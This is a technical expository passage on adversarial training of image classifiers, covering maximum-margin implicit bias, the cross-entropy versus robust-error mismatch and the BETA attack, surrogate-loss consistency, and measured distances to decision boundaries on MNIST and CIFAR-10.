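Nar and colleagues derive their theorem from a result that seems to contradict it, Soudry and colleagues' proof that gradient descent finds the maximum margin. The classifier in Soudry and colleagues' main theorem has no bias, so its boundary always passes through the origin. The usual way to add a bias b is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat b as its weight. The theorem then applies in the enlarged space, where gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² subject to every signed score being at least 1. The true maximum-margin boundary minimises ‖w‖² alone under the same constraints. Soudry and colleagues point out this difference, and Nar and colleagues work out how much it can shrink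 the margin.

This loss of margin can occur with only two points. Suppose one is at (101, √99) and the other, from the opposite class, is at (99, √99). The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 100, at distance 1 from both. That boundary needs w = (1, 0) and b = −100, which makes the penalty ‖w‖² + b² large. The solution with the smallest penalty has w = (1, −√99) and b = −1. Its boundary still passes halfway between the points, but at about 84 degrees to the vertical, so each point is only 0.1 away. In the enlarged space, the tilted boundary has a margin of about 0.1 and the vertical one a margin of 0.01. Gradient descent finds the maximum margin in the enlarged space, where distances differ from those an attacker faces in the original space.

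The extra weight of −√99 is on the second coordinate, which is the same for both points and so cannot help separate them. It arises because each update adds a multiple of one class's inputs to w and subtracts a multiple of the other's. If the two multiples differ, the shared coordinate does not fully cancel, and the amount left in direction k is BΔ_k, the term in the bound.

The bound has limited predictive value because B depends on training. Nar and colleagues remark that a larger Σ_k Δ_k² makes a poor margin more likely, but B can move closer to zero as the Δ_k grow. If the shared coordinate in the example is 1 instead of √99, B is −50 and the margin falls to 0.02. If it is 1,000, B is about −0.0001 and the margin is 0.995. Subtracting the mean from both points moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where gradient descent finds the full margin of 1. The loss function is the same in every case,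 so small margins result from the position of the data and the treatment of the bias as well as from cross-entropy. Nar and colleagues also write that poor margins are not unique to this loss.

### From features to images

Nar and colleagues apply the theorem to a neural network by treating the outputs of the next-to-last layer, the network's features, as the inputs to a linear classifier. In their network for planes and horses, the features lay in a two-dimensional subspace after training by gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, or with batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs across a batch of images, 20 of 84 principal components captured almost all the variance. The features vary in few directions, as the theorem requires.

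Low dimension alone does not make the margin small. If the features span a subspace that passes through the origin, Δ_k is zero in every direction outside it, and the bound is γ. Nar and colleagues also prove that features produced by a linear layer with initial weights of zero have rank at most 1. These features lie on a line through the origin, so the bound is again γ. For the bound to fall well below γ, the features must be displaced from the origin in a direction that does not separate the classes, and B must not be too small. Such displacement is plausible in a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), because their outputs are never negative, but counting principal components does not measure it.

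A small margin between features also need not mean a small margin between images. The earlier layers can stretch some distances and shrink others, and an attacker can change only the image. Nar and colleagues trained networks with a logistic loss on differences between the features of opposite classes. This loss provably gives a linear classifier the maximum margin, but in their networks it failed to produce a large margin in input space. They suggest that a margin can be large in the feature layer and still very small in the image if the output of the earlier layers changes steeply with the input.

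Theorems about whole networks may also bound the input margin only loosely. They mostly concern homogeneous networks, such as fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) reports that once such a network reaches perfect training accuracy, a margin that depends on the training algorithm starts to increase. This margin is the smallest signed score divided by a power of the size of the weights. Small weights limit how steeply the score can change with the input, so a large margin of this kind guarantees a minimum input margin, but that minimum can be far below the true distance to the decision boundary.

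Training does not necessarily maximise even this margin. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that any limit of training satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem, which are equations and inequalities that describe a kind of stationary point. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases, including two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, such a point may not even be a local maximum of the margin.

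The margin also depends on the optimiser. On a simple linear data set, Soudry and colleagues found that plain gradient descent converged to the maximum ℓ2 margin but Adam did not. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly defines the margin relative to a chosen norm on the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the KKT result beyond homogeneous networks under further assumptions, again for ordinary training.

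### What carries over to adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights if any point's margin is below ε, because larger weights raise that point's worst-case loss. With points at +1 and −1 and ε = 0.5, this rules out the boundary at 0.9. Gao and colleagues' argument still applies to the remaining boundaries, since any position between −0.5 and +0.5 can bring the worst-case loss towards zero, but all of them are at least 0.5 from both points.

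Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, make this precise for a linear classifier without a bias term, trained with the exponential loss. If ε is smaller than γ, measured in the norm of the attack, the worst-case loss can approach zero but no finite weights reach it, so the scale of the weights keeps growing, as in ordinary training. If ε is larger than γ, a unique finite set of weights minimises the loss. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights.

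Nar and colleagues expected adversarial training to reduce the margin problem but not remove it. They describe adversarial training as inflating each training point by the perturbation budget, and argue that cross-entropy will still leave the boundary close to the inflated points. They offer this as a remark, without proof or experiment. In their linear setting, a budget of 0.5 rules out the tilted boundary at distance 0.1 but does not guarantee the full distance of 1.

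Li and colleagues prove that, for ℓ2 perturbations and a classifier with no bias term, adversarial training with ε below γ converges to the same maximum-margin direction as ordinary training, so the boundary does reach the full distance in the limit. The attack subtracts the same ε from every margin, which doesn't change which boundary has the largest margin. Adversarial training can converge faster, with an error of roughly 1/√T after T steps instead of 1/log T, but only if ε moves towards γ as T increases. At a fixed ε, their bound on the growth of the weights is still logarithmic.

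Training with ℓ∞ perturbations changes which boundary the classifier converges to. Suppose inputs have 101 features. In one class the first feature is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1, and in the opposite class every sign is reversed. Ordinary gradient descent converges to weights proportional to these values. The resulting ℓ2 margin of 1.41 is the largest possible, but changing every feature by only 0.18 is enough to reach the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an ℓ∞ margin of 1. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training converges to the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. In this example, any perturbation budget between 0.1 and 1 leads to the classifier that uses only the first feature. So ordinary cross-entropy training can converge fully, with no bias term to tilt the boundary, and still leave a small margin in the norm that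 an attacker uses.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, find a similar division in a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training provably suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The weight updates minimise cross-entropy in both cases, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference. Li and Li argue that explaining why networks are fragile requires a non-linear model, because under ℓ2 perturbations ordinary training already gives a linear classifier the most robust boundary.

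Liu and Chan's measurements on real images are consistent with this. With the same weight decay of 0.0001, the mean effective margin on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.23 after ordinary training and 1.03 after adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 83% and 64% respectively, so the two averages cover different sets of images.

Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that adversarial training of a deep linear network on separable data leads the product of its weight matrices to the maximum-margin direction of the original data. A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linear units, so its boundary is still flat. Their result for non-linear homogeneous networks concerns the margin of the adversarial examples instead.

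The proofs do not yet cover the networks used in practice. Li and colleagues rely on an exact formula for the worst perturbation, but PGD only approximates the worst perturbation in a deep network. Homogeneous networks exclude the residual connections and normalisation layers of standard image classifiers. Li and colleagues also adversarially trained a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits 2 and 9, and found that loss and accuracy on clean training images improved faster than under ordinary training. They did not report margins for this network, and they list a proper definition of the margin for neural networks as an open problem.

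The margin results also apply after the classifier has separated all the perturbed training points. A linear classifier cannot separate them when the perturbation budget exceeds γ.

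## Where do cross-entropy and robust accuracy pull apart?

Adversarial training aims to reduce the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can make the model misclassify. This share changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Training therefore minimises cross-entropy instead, as a smooth surrogate for the error.

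Cross-entropy is a safe substitute for the error rate when training the model. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2 and no prediction has a negative loss, so the average loss divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error rate. For example, an average worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10%.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting cross-entropy for classification error is unsafe for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error need not produce an error. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image in a ten-class problem. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each, so the prediction is still correct, with a loss of 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and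 a single rival 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

With K classes, a correct prediction can have a loss as high as ln K, while a wrong one can have a loss as low as ln 2. A prediction whose loss falls between those values could be correct or wrong. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so the mismatch disappears.

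### A classifier that fools the cross-entropy attack

Robey and colleagues give a linear classifier that lets an attacker make this choice within one budget, a possibility the ten-class example left open. The classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives its three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean point is (0, −1), its true class is the first, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8.

| Input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
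|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), clean | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | correct |
| (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

The second row gives the exact maximum of cross-entropy within the budget, so a better optimiser would not help. The nearest boundary is about 0.71 away along a diagonal, but the attack moves straight up between the two rival classes and reaches neither. For any budget between 0.71 and 1, an exact cross-entropy attack on this point fails even though an adversarial example exists.

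The reason is visible when cross-entropy is written in terms of score differences:

L = log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j − z_y)).

Cross-entropy increases with a sum that has one term for each wrong class. An attacker can raise this sum by bringing the logits of several wrong classes close to the true class's logit at once, but an error requires one of them to exceed it. With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the loss is highest where the logit margin is lowest, and an exact cross-entropy attack finds an error whenever one exists.

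With more than two classes, the mismatch affects only uncertain predictions. If the true class has a probability above one half at the point of highest loss, the loss there is below ln 2, so no allowed perturbation causes an error. The mismatch also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all three scores in the example by 5 leaves the decision boundaries unchanged, but one rival's exponential then dominates the sum, and the cross-entropy attack finds the error. Much larger logits cause the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found in published defences.

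The mismatch between cross-entropy and robust accuracy seems to weaken a cross-entropy attack only slightly on a network trained with plain adversarial training. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points lower under the full AutoAttack ensemble than under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. That difference also includes any failures of the cross-entropy attack that have other causes.

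### Giving the attacker its own objective

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the model and change what the attacker maximises. For each wrong class j they take the score difference z_j − z_y, which they call the negative margin. The attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that make it largest. If the largest value is positive, that perturbation causes an error. If it is not, no perturbation within the budget does. The training problem becomes

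min over θ of the average of L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* maximises, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) among the wrong classes j.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The model and the attacker now optimise different quantities, so the game is non-zero-sum.

This leads to the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which runs a separate search for each wrong class, nine of them on CIFAR-10. Each step raises one score difference with an ordinary optimiser such as RMSprop, then projects the perturbation back into the budget. After all the searches, BETA keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. In the three-class example, it targets each wrong class in turn and finds an error both times. The training method, BETA-AT, takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA returns.

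The guarantee holds only for an exact maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find. Danskin's theorem also applies only if the perturbation maximises the same loss that the weight update lowers, so it does not cover BETA-AT with more than two classes, where the two objectives differ.

Robey and colleagues tested BETA-AT on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and a budget of 8/255. Their main concern was robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. For each method, they compared the checkpoint that did best on validation images with the last one.

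| Training method | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy under the 10-step PGD attack fell by 6.8 points for PGD training and 0.3 points for BETA-AT with the same number of steps. The contrast is much smaller under Auto-PGD, where PGD training lost only 1.7 points. Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, so it is odd that the last PGD-trained checkpoint was more accurate under it than under 10-step PGD, and the 6.8-point drop deserves some caution.

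At the best checkpoint, the two methods have nearly the same robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%. Correcting the attacker's objective therefore barely changed the highest robustness reached in training, although clean accuracy was somewhat higher, at 85.4% against 83.7%. BETA-AT also needs nine times as many attack steps per image because it runs a separate set for each wrong class. The 20-step version gained about one point under Auto-PGD but used 18 times as many attack steps as PGD training.

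Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because BETA-AT also searches much harder for each perturbation. If they are right, robust overfitting should disappear in two-class problems, where the attacker's surrogate is already correct. Their experiments do not test this prediction, because they all used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

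The case for using BETA to measure robustness is stronger. On nine leading models from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave a robust accuracy within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time on average. But this performance is due more to the margin objective than to BETA's particular algorithm, because a targeted version of Auto-PGD, a component of AutoAttack that also works on differences between logits, matched or beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

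### How scores can shrink to zero while errors remain

With two classes, the attacker can safely maximise cross-entropy, but a different problem remains for the model as training approaches the lowest possible loss.

A classifier's surrogate risk is its average surrogate loss over the whole data distribution. A surrogate loss is consistent if the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate risk does. The logistic and hinge losses are both consistent in ordinary two-class classification. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent once an attacker can move the inputs. A loss is convex if its average value at any two scores is at least its value at their midpoint. Two-class cross-entropy is the logistic loss, which is convex, so the result applies to it.

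*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a counterexample that shows how the failure happens. Both classes are equally common and have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius R, so an input carries no information about its label. The attacker's budget is 2R, enough to move any point to any other point in the ball. The lowest possible robust error is one half, which a classifier achieves by predicting the same class everywhere.

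Let φ(u) be the loss at signed score u. When both labels are equally likely, a score of α has an average loss of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. So no classifier can have a surrogate risk below φ(0), which is ln 2 for the logistic loss. A score of zero everywhere achieves this minimum.

Now suppose a classifier scores 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can give every point labelled +1 a score of −1/n by moving it away from the centre, and every point labelled −1 a score of 1/n by moving it to the centre. Every point is then misclassified with a signed score of −1/n, so the robust error is 100% for every n, but the surrogate risk is only φ(−1/n). For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at n = 10, 0.698 at n = 100 and 0.694 at n = 1,000, against an optimum of 0.693. As n grows, the surrogate risk approaches its optimum while the robust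 error stays at twice its minimum. As its weight shrinks towards zero, the one-dimensional example with points at ±0.5 behaves in much the same way.

The limit of this sequence, a score of zero everywhere, has the optimal robust error of one half, because Frank and Niles-Weed count a score of zero as a prediction of −1. But training only approaches a limit, and tiny scores of both signs can be arbitrarily close to it. The example is consistent with the upper bound on the error, which is 100% here because the loss of ln 2 is divided by ln 2.

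### Which losses avoid the failure

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only way for consistency to fail. They assume a loss that is continuous, never negative, never increases with the signed score, and tends to zero for large scores. Such a loss is consistent under attack exactly when

inf over α of [½φ(α) + ½φ(−α)] < φ(0).

The condition requires that, when the labels are equally likely, a score favoring one of them has a lower average loss than a score of zero. The optimal scores then stay at least a fixed distance from zero, which rules out the shrinking sequence. The table gives both sides of the condition for five losses.

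| Loss | φ(u) | φ(0) | Lowest average cost | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(u)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 1/(1 + exp(u − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − u/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The sigmoid loss is not convex, but it is still inconsistent because its average value is 0.5 at every score, so a score of zero is as good as any other. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting the loss to fix this and conjectured that the shifted loss would be consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed then confirmed.

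*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), an earlier paper on linear models, describes the losses that succeed as penalising predictions too close to the decision boundary. This resembles the argument that cross-entropy leaves points near the boundary, but in these proofs "close" means that the score is small. A small score, like a small logit margin, does not by itself mean that a point is near the boundary in input space.

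Results for restricted families of classifiers depend heavily on definitions. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* argues against convex losses for linear models using calibration, a version of consistency that considers one input at a time. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) replies that the linear result does not settle calibration in its full sense, and proves that calibration fails for other families, including one built from ReLUs. Meunier and colleagues object that both papers count a score of exactly zero as an error whatever the label, a rule under which no convex loss would be consistent even without an attacker.

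### When the failure does not apply

The counterexample depends on inputs that the attacker can make ambiguous. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error on a distribution, the usual surrogates are consistent on it. For the logistic loss, the upper bound explains why. The robust error cannot exceed the worst-case loss divided by ln 2, and that loss can approach zero if zero robust error is possible. The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy with any number of classes. For linear models, *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* finds that convex losses can be calibrated if the labels are not too noisy.

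Zero robust error is probably achievable on image training sets at the usual budgets, since photographs of different classes are rarely within 2ε of each other. A network that brought its average worst-case training loss close to zero would be robust on nearly all its training images, even though cross-entropy is inconsistent in general. An average loss of 0.7 doesn't guarantee this, because the upper bound on robust error then exceeds 100%.

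These theorems also allow the classifier to be any measurable function, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the shrinking sequence in the counterexample or the robust classifier in the positive result. Neither theorem covers what gradient descent will find.

Consistency also does not establish how quickly robust error falls as the surrogate risk is minimised. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, for the ρ-margin loss, the excess robust error is bounded by a linear function of the excess surrogate risk, but they leave other losses open. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) addresses this gap and notes that earlier characterisations of consistency give no convergence rates.

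### Where the boundary goes when robust error itself is minimised

Even if an optimiser could minimise robust error directly, its decision boundary might still be poorly placed for clean inputs. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far this boundary can move from that of the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its more likely label and so makes as few clean errors as possible.

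A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Two classes have normal distributions with means +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first class is e (about 2.7) times as common as the second. The Bayes boundary lies where the two densities, weighted by how common the classes are, are equal, at x = −0.5. Under attack, the best threshold t is where the first class's density at t + ε equals the second's at t − ε, because points at those two places are the last that the attacker can carry across. Solving for t gives

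t = −0.5/(1 − ε).

The boundary therefore moves roughly in proportion to the budget ε, by about 0.056 when ε is 0.1 and by 0.125 when ε is 0.2.

Morris and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of dimensions. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, then within any bounded region the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' decision regions (the largest gap between them) is at most a constant times ε. If the boundary is only locally Lipschitz, which allows corners, the bound is a constant times √ε. They argue, partly from heuristic calculations, that these rates are the best possible. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)) for inputs with d values, which hardly shrinks as ε decreases when d is in the thousands.

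The theorem covers two classes and any norm, with smoothness defined for that norm. It assumes that the densities are continuous, that their sum is positive everywhere, and that near the Bayes boundary their difference grows at least linearly with distance from the boundary. The classifier may assign any region of input space to either class. Earlier proofs that robustness conflicts with accuracy concerned linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues present their result as evidence that sufficiently flexible classifiers can largely avoid this conflict.

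For images, the bound is too loose to be informative. In the smooth case, its constant typically grows in proportion to d. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and ε is 8/255, so their product is about 96. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the bound rules anything out only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

The version for finite training sets also assumes that both classes have at least some minimum density throughout the region, so any input could have either label. This assumption is implausible for photographs of dogs and cats, and far from the separable data for which cross-entropy is consistent. In the smooth case, the result also needs on the order of ε^(−2d) samples or more, which is over 10^9,000 for CIFAR-10.

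The theorem shows that, in principle, minimising robust error need not put the decision boundary far from where maximising clean accuracy would put it. But it applies to exact minimisers of the error count, so it doesn't establish where training with cross-entropy and PGD puts a network's boundary.

### The lowest worst-case cross-entropy that data allow

A high worst-case loss may mean that the model is poor or that no model could do better on the data. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, distinguish these cases by computing the lowest worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier can reach on a given data set.

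For each training point, let ψ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true class anywhere within the budget. The worst-case loss at the point is −log ψ. If the attacker can move several points with different labels to the same input, their values of ψ add up to at most 1, because the probabilities at that input add up to 1. The lower bound is the smallest average of −log ψ that satisfies all such constraints. For two conflicting points it is ln 2, as in the earlier argument about classes less than 2ε apart.

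An example with three points shows how the loss and the error can differ. The points are at −1, 0 and +1, their labels are −1, +1 and −1, and the budget is 0.6. The middle point conflicts with each outer point, but the outer points do not conflict with each other. The average loss is lowest, at 0.64, when ψ is 1/3 for the middle point and 2/3 for the others. A classifier that gives the label −1 a probability of 2/3 everywhere reaches this minimum. Under attack, it gets two of the three points right, the most any classifier can.

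Another classifier might give the label −1 a probability of 0.99 everywhere. Its robust accuracy is the same, but its average worst-case loss is 1.54, more than twice the optimal 0.64. Even at the optimum, dividing the loss by ln 2 gives an upper bound of 92% on the robust error, which is actually 33%.

García Trillos and García Trillos show that the corresponding bound for the error count has the same constraints but uses ψ itself instead of its logarithm. Here, the solution sets ψ to 0 for the middle point and 1 for the others. The cross-entropy solution cannot set ψ to 0 for any point, because a probability of zero has an infinite loss. Training with cross-entropy can therefore still lower the loss by adjusting the probabilities for points that the model cannot classify robustly, even when this prevents no errors.

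The bound assumes an exact attacker and allows any measurable classifier, so it holds for networks of every architecture on the same data. For a finite training set, computing it is a convex optimisation problem. The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes, but leaving out those that involve many classes still gives a valid, if lower, bound. The bound does not show whether training can reach it. If very few CIFAR-10 training images of different classes conflict at a budget of 8/255, as seems likely, the bound for the training set is close to zero. Nearly all the worst-case loss left on that set after adversarial training would then come from the limits of the network or its optimisation rather than from overlap between the classes.

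## Do clean training points move nearer to the boundary or farther from it?

On average, adversarial training leaves clean images farther from the decision boundary than ordinary training does. But a single update can move the boundary away from some images and towards others.

### Average distances during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance to the decision boundary throughout training, estimating it after every epoch on random samples of training and test images. They used a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a fully connected network on MNIST.

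They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. The length of the resulting perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. When DeepFool found no small perturbation, they added random noise to the image and tried again.

Before ordinary training began, the images were very close to the boundary. Their average distance from it jumped during the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. The average was about the same for training and test images. The decline continued while test accuracy was still improving, so Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting caused it. They also doubt that the networks were too small to maintain larger distances, because the same architectures did so under adversarial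 training.

This decline is consistent with the theorems showing that gradient descent increases the margin. Those theorems cover only the smallest margin in the training set, which can rise while the average distance falls. For deep networks, they also define the margin by the network's output scores rather than by distance to the boundary.

Mickisch and colleagues ran adversarial training by replacing half the images in every batch with versions perturbed by PGD, keeping the same architectures and cross-entropy loss. The average distance to the boundary jumped in the first epoch as before, but then stayed much higher than under ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST it drifted down slightly, starting later than under ordinary training. On MNIST it drifted up, and was nearly twice as large in ℓ2 as under ordinary training. The attack used ℓ∞ perturbations, so the gain extended to a norm that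 the training had not targeted.

On Fashion-MNIST, clean images ended adversarial training slightly nearer to the boundary than they had been early in the same run, but much farther from it than in the ordinarily trained network.

These data sets are easy, and half of each training batch was clean images, whereas plain adversarial training uses only perturbed ones. The paper's abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the appendix leaves those results to a future version.

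### Misclassified images approach from the other side

The averages include images that the network misclassifies. These lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so the boundary has to reach them before the network can classify them correctly.

Mickisch and colleagues found that, under both ordinary and adversarial training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones and moved closer still as training went on. They argue that cross-entropy pushes the boundary towards misclassified images because it penalises mistakes. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one, so the average distances largely followed the same images.

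Training makes progress on a misclassified image when the boundary gets closer to it, but this lowers the average distance across all images. Suppose two correctly classified images are 6 and 4 units from the boundary and a misclassified one is 5 units away, so the average is 5. If the boundary moves to within 1 unit of the misclassified image and the other distances stay the same, the average falls to about 3.7, even though the correctly classified images are no easier to attack.

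The average for correctly classified images can fall in the same way. If the boundary then passes the third image and stops 1 unit beyond it, the network has three correct images at distances of 6, 4 and 1. The average drops from 5 to 3.7, even though the network has gained a correct prediction and lost no margin on the other two images.

This effect cannot explain the whole decline under ordinary training. Mickisch and colleagues also found that margins generally shrank among correctly classified images. On MNIST, the error rate quickly fell almost to zero, leaving few images to cross the boundary, yet the average distance still declined slightly.

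### Distances in trained CIFAR-10 networks

Paiton and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 indicate that adversarial training increases boundary distances. Their introduction states the same, but their abstract refers to how much the distances "reduce".

For each of the 100 test images, an optimiser searched for a short perturbation that changed the prediction, then for another at right angles to the first, and so on, up to 50 directions. The first direction gives the best estimate of the input margin.

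The paper reports accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Each figure is the network's accuracy on the full test set multiplied by a whole percentage. Dividing the figure by that accuracy therefore gives the percentage of the 100 images whose nearest known boundary point was farther away than the given length.

| ℓ2 distance from the image | Ordinary training: images with a larger margin | Adversarial training: images with a larger margin |
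|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% |

The median margin was between 0.1 and 0.25 after ordinary training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.5, so it was at least twice as large and probably several times as large. The boundary was also farther away in directions other than the nearest one. Along the tenth direction, it was within 0.25 for 89% of the images in the ordinarily trained network and for none in the adversarially trained one.

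Results on MNIST are similar. About 2% of images were more than an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the boundary after ordinary training, compared with about 70% after adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues trained each type of MNIST network from five random starting points and found little variation between them. For CIFAR-10, they used one network of each type per architecture. The training method affected the distances far more than the choice between ResNet-50 and WideResNet did.

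Like DeepFool, this search gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. If it worked less well on the adversarially trained network, part of the gap would be measurement error, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

These were test images, but Mickisch and colleagues found that training and test images were at similar distances from the boundary after ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks are often more robust on their training images than on test images, so their training images are probably at least as far from the boundary as their test images.

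### A wide spread around the average

The average margin can be large even when many images are vulnerable. Robust accuracy at several budgets gives an estimate of how the margins are spread, because an image counts as robust only if its margin exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at several budgets for a WideResNet that they trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8 pixel units.

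| Attack budget (pixel units) | Test images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% |
| 2 | 79.1% |
| 4 | 71.2% |
| 8 | 53.2% |
| 12 | 32.9% |
| 16 | 16.1% |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the share of images in each band. About 7% of all test images were classified correctly but had a margin of 2 units or less, while 16% had a margin above 16. Overall, 32% were classified correctly when clean but were vulnerable within the training budget. A single snapshot cannot show whether these images were moving towards the boundary or away from it when training stopped.

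### The speed of the boundary relative to one image

To find which way points move, Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast one image's input margin changes as the weights change. They treat training as continuous, so the weights θ(t) change smoothly with time t, at rate θ′. Under gradient descent, θ′ is minus the gradient of the loss.

Let x be a correctly classified image, x̂(t) the nearest boundary point and R(t) the distance between them. The speed s is the rate of change of R. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away and the image is becoming more robust.

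The derivation starts from two facts about x̂. It always lies on the boundary, so the logit margin φ there stays at zero. Differentiating φ(x̂(t), θ(t)) = 0 with respect to time gives

∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇_θφ · θ′ = 0.

The first term is the change in the logit margin due to the movement of x̂. The second is the change at a fixed input due to the new weights. They must cancel, because otherwise x̂ would leave the boundary.

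The other fact is that x̂ is the nearest boundary point, so no small slide along the boundary can shorten the distance. For a smooth norm such as ℓ2, this requires

∇ₓφ = −λ ∇ₓ‖x̂ − x‖

for some positive number λ. Under the ℓ2 norm, this means that the logit margin rises fastest in the direction straight back towards x. The gradient of a norm always has a dual norm of 1, so taking the dual norm of both sides gives λ = ‖∇ₓφ‖*.

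The speed follows from the chain rule:

s = ∇ₓ‖x̂ − x‖ · x̂′ = −(1/λ) ∇ₓφ · x̂′ = (1/λ) ∇_θφ · θ′.

The second step uses the fact that x̂ is nearest, and the third uses the fact that it stays on the boundary. Substituting for λ gives the final formula, with both gradients taken at x̂:

s = (∇_θφ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖*.

The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the true class's logit margin at the old boundary point. If it is positive, that point is now classified correctly and the boundary moves outwards. The denominator is how steeply the margin changes across input space, so the same change in margin moves the boundary farther where the margin is flatter.

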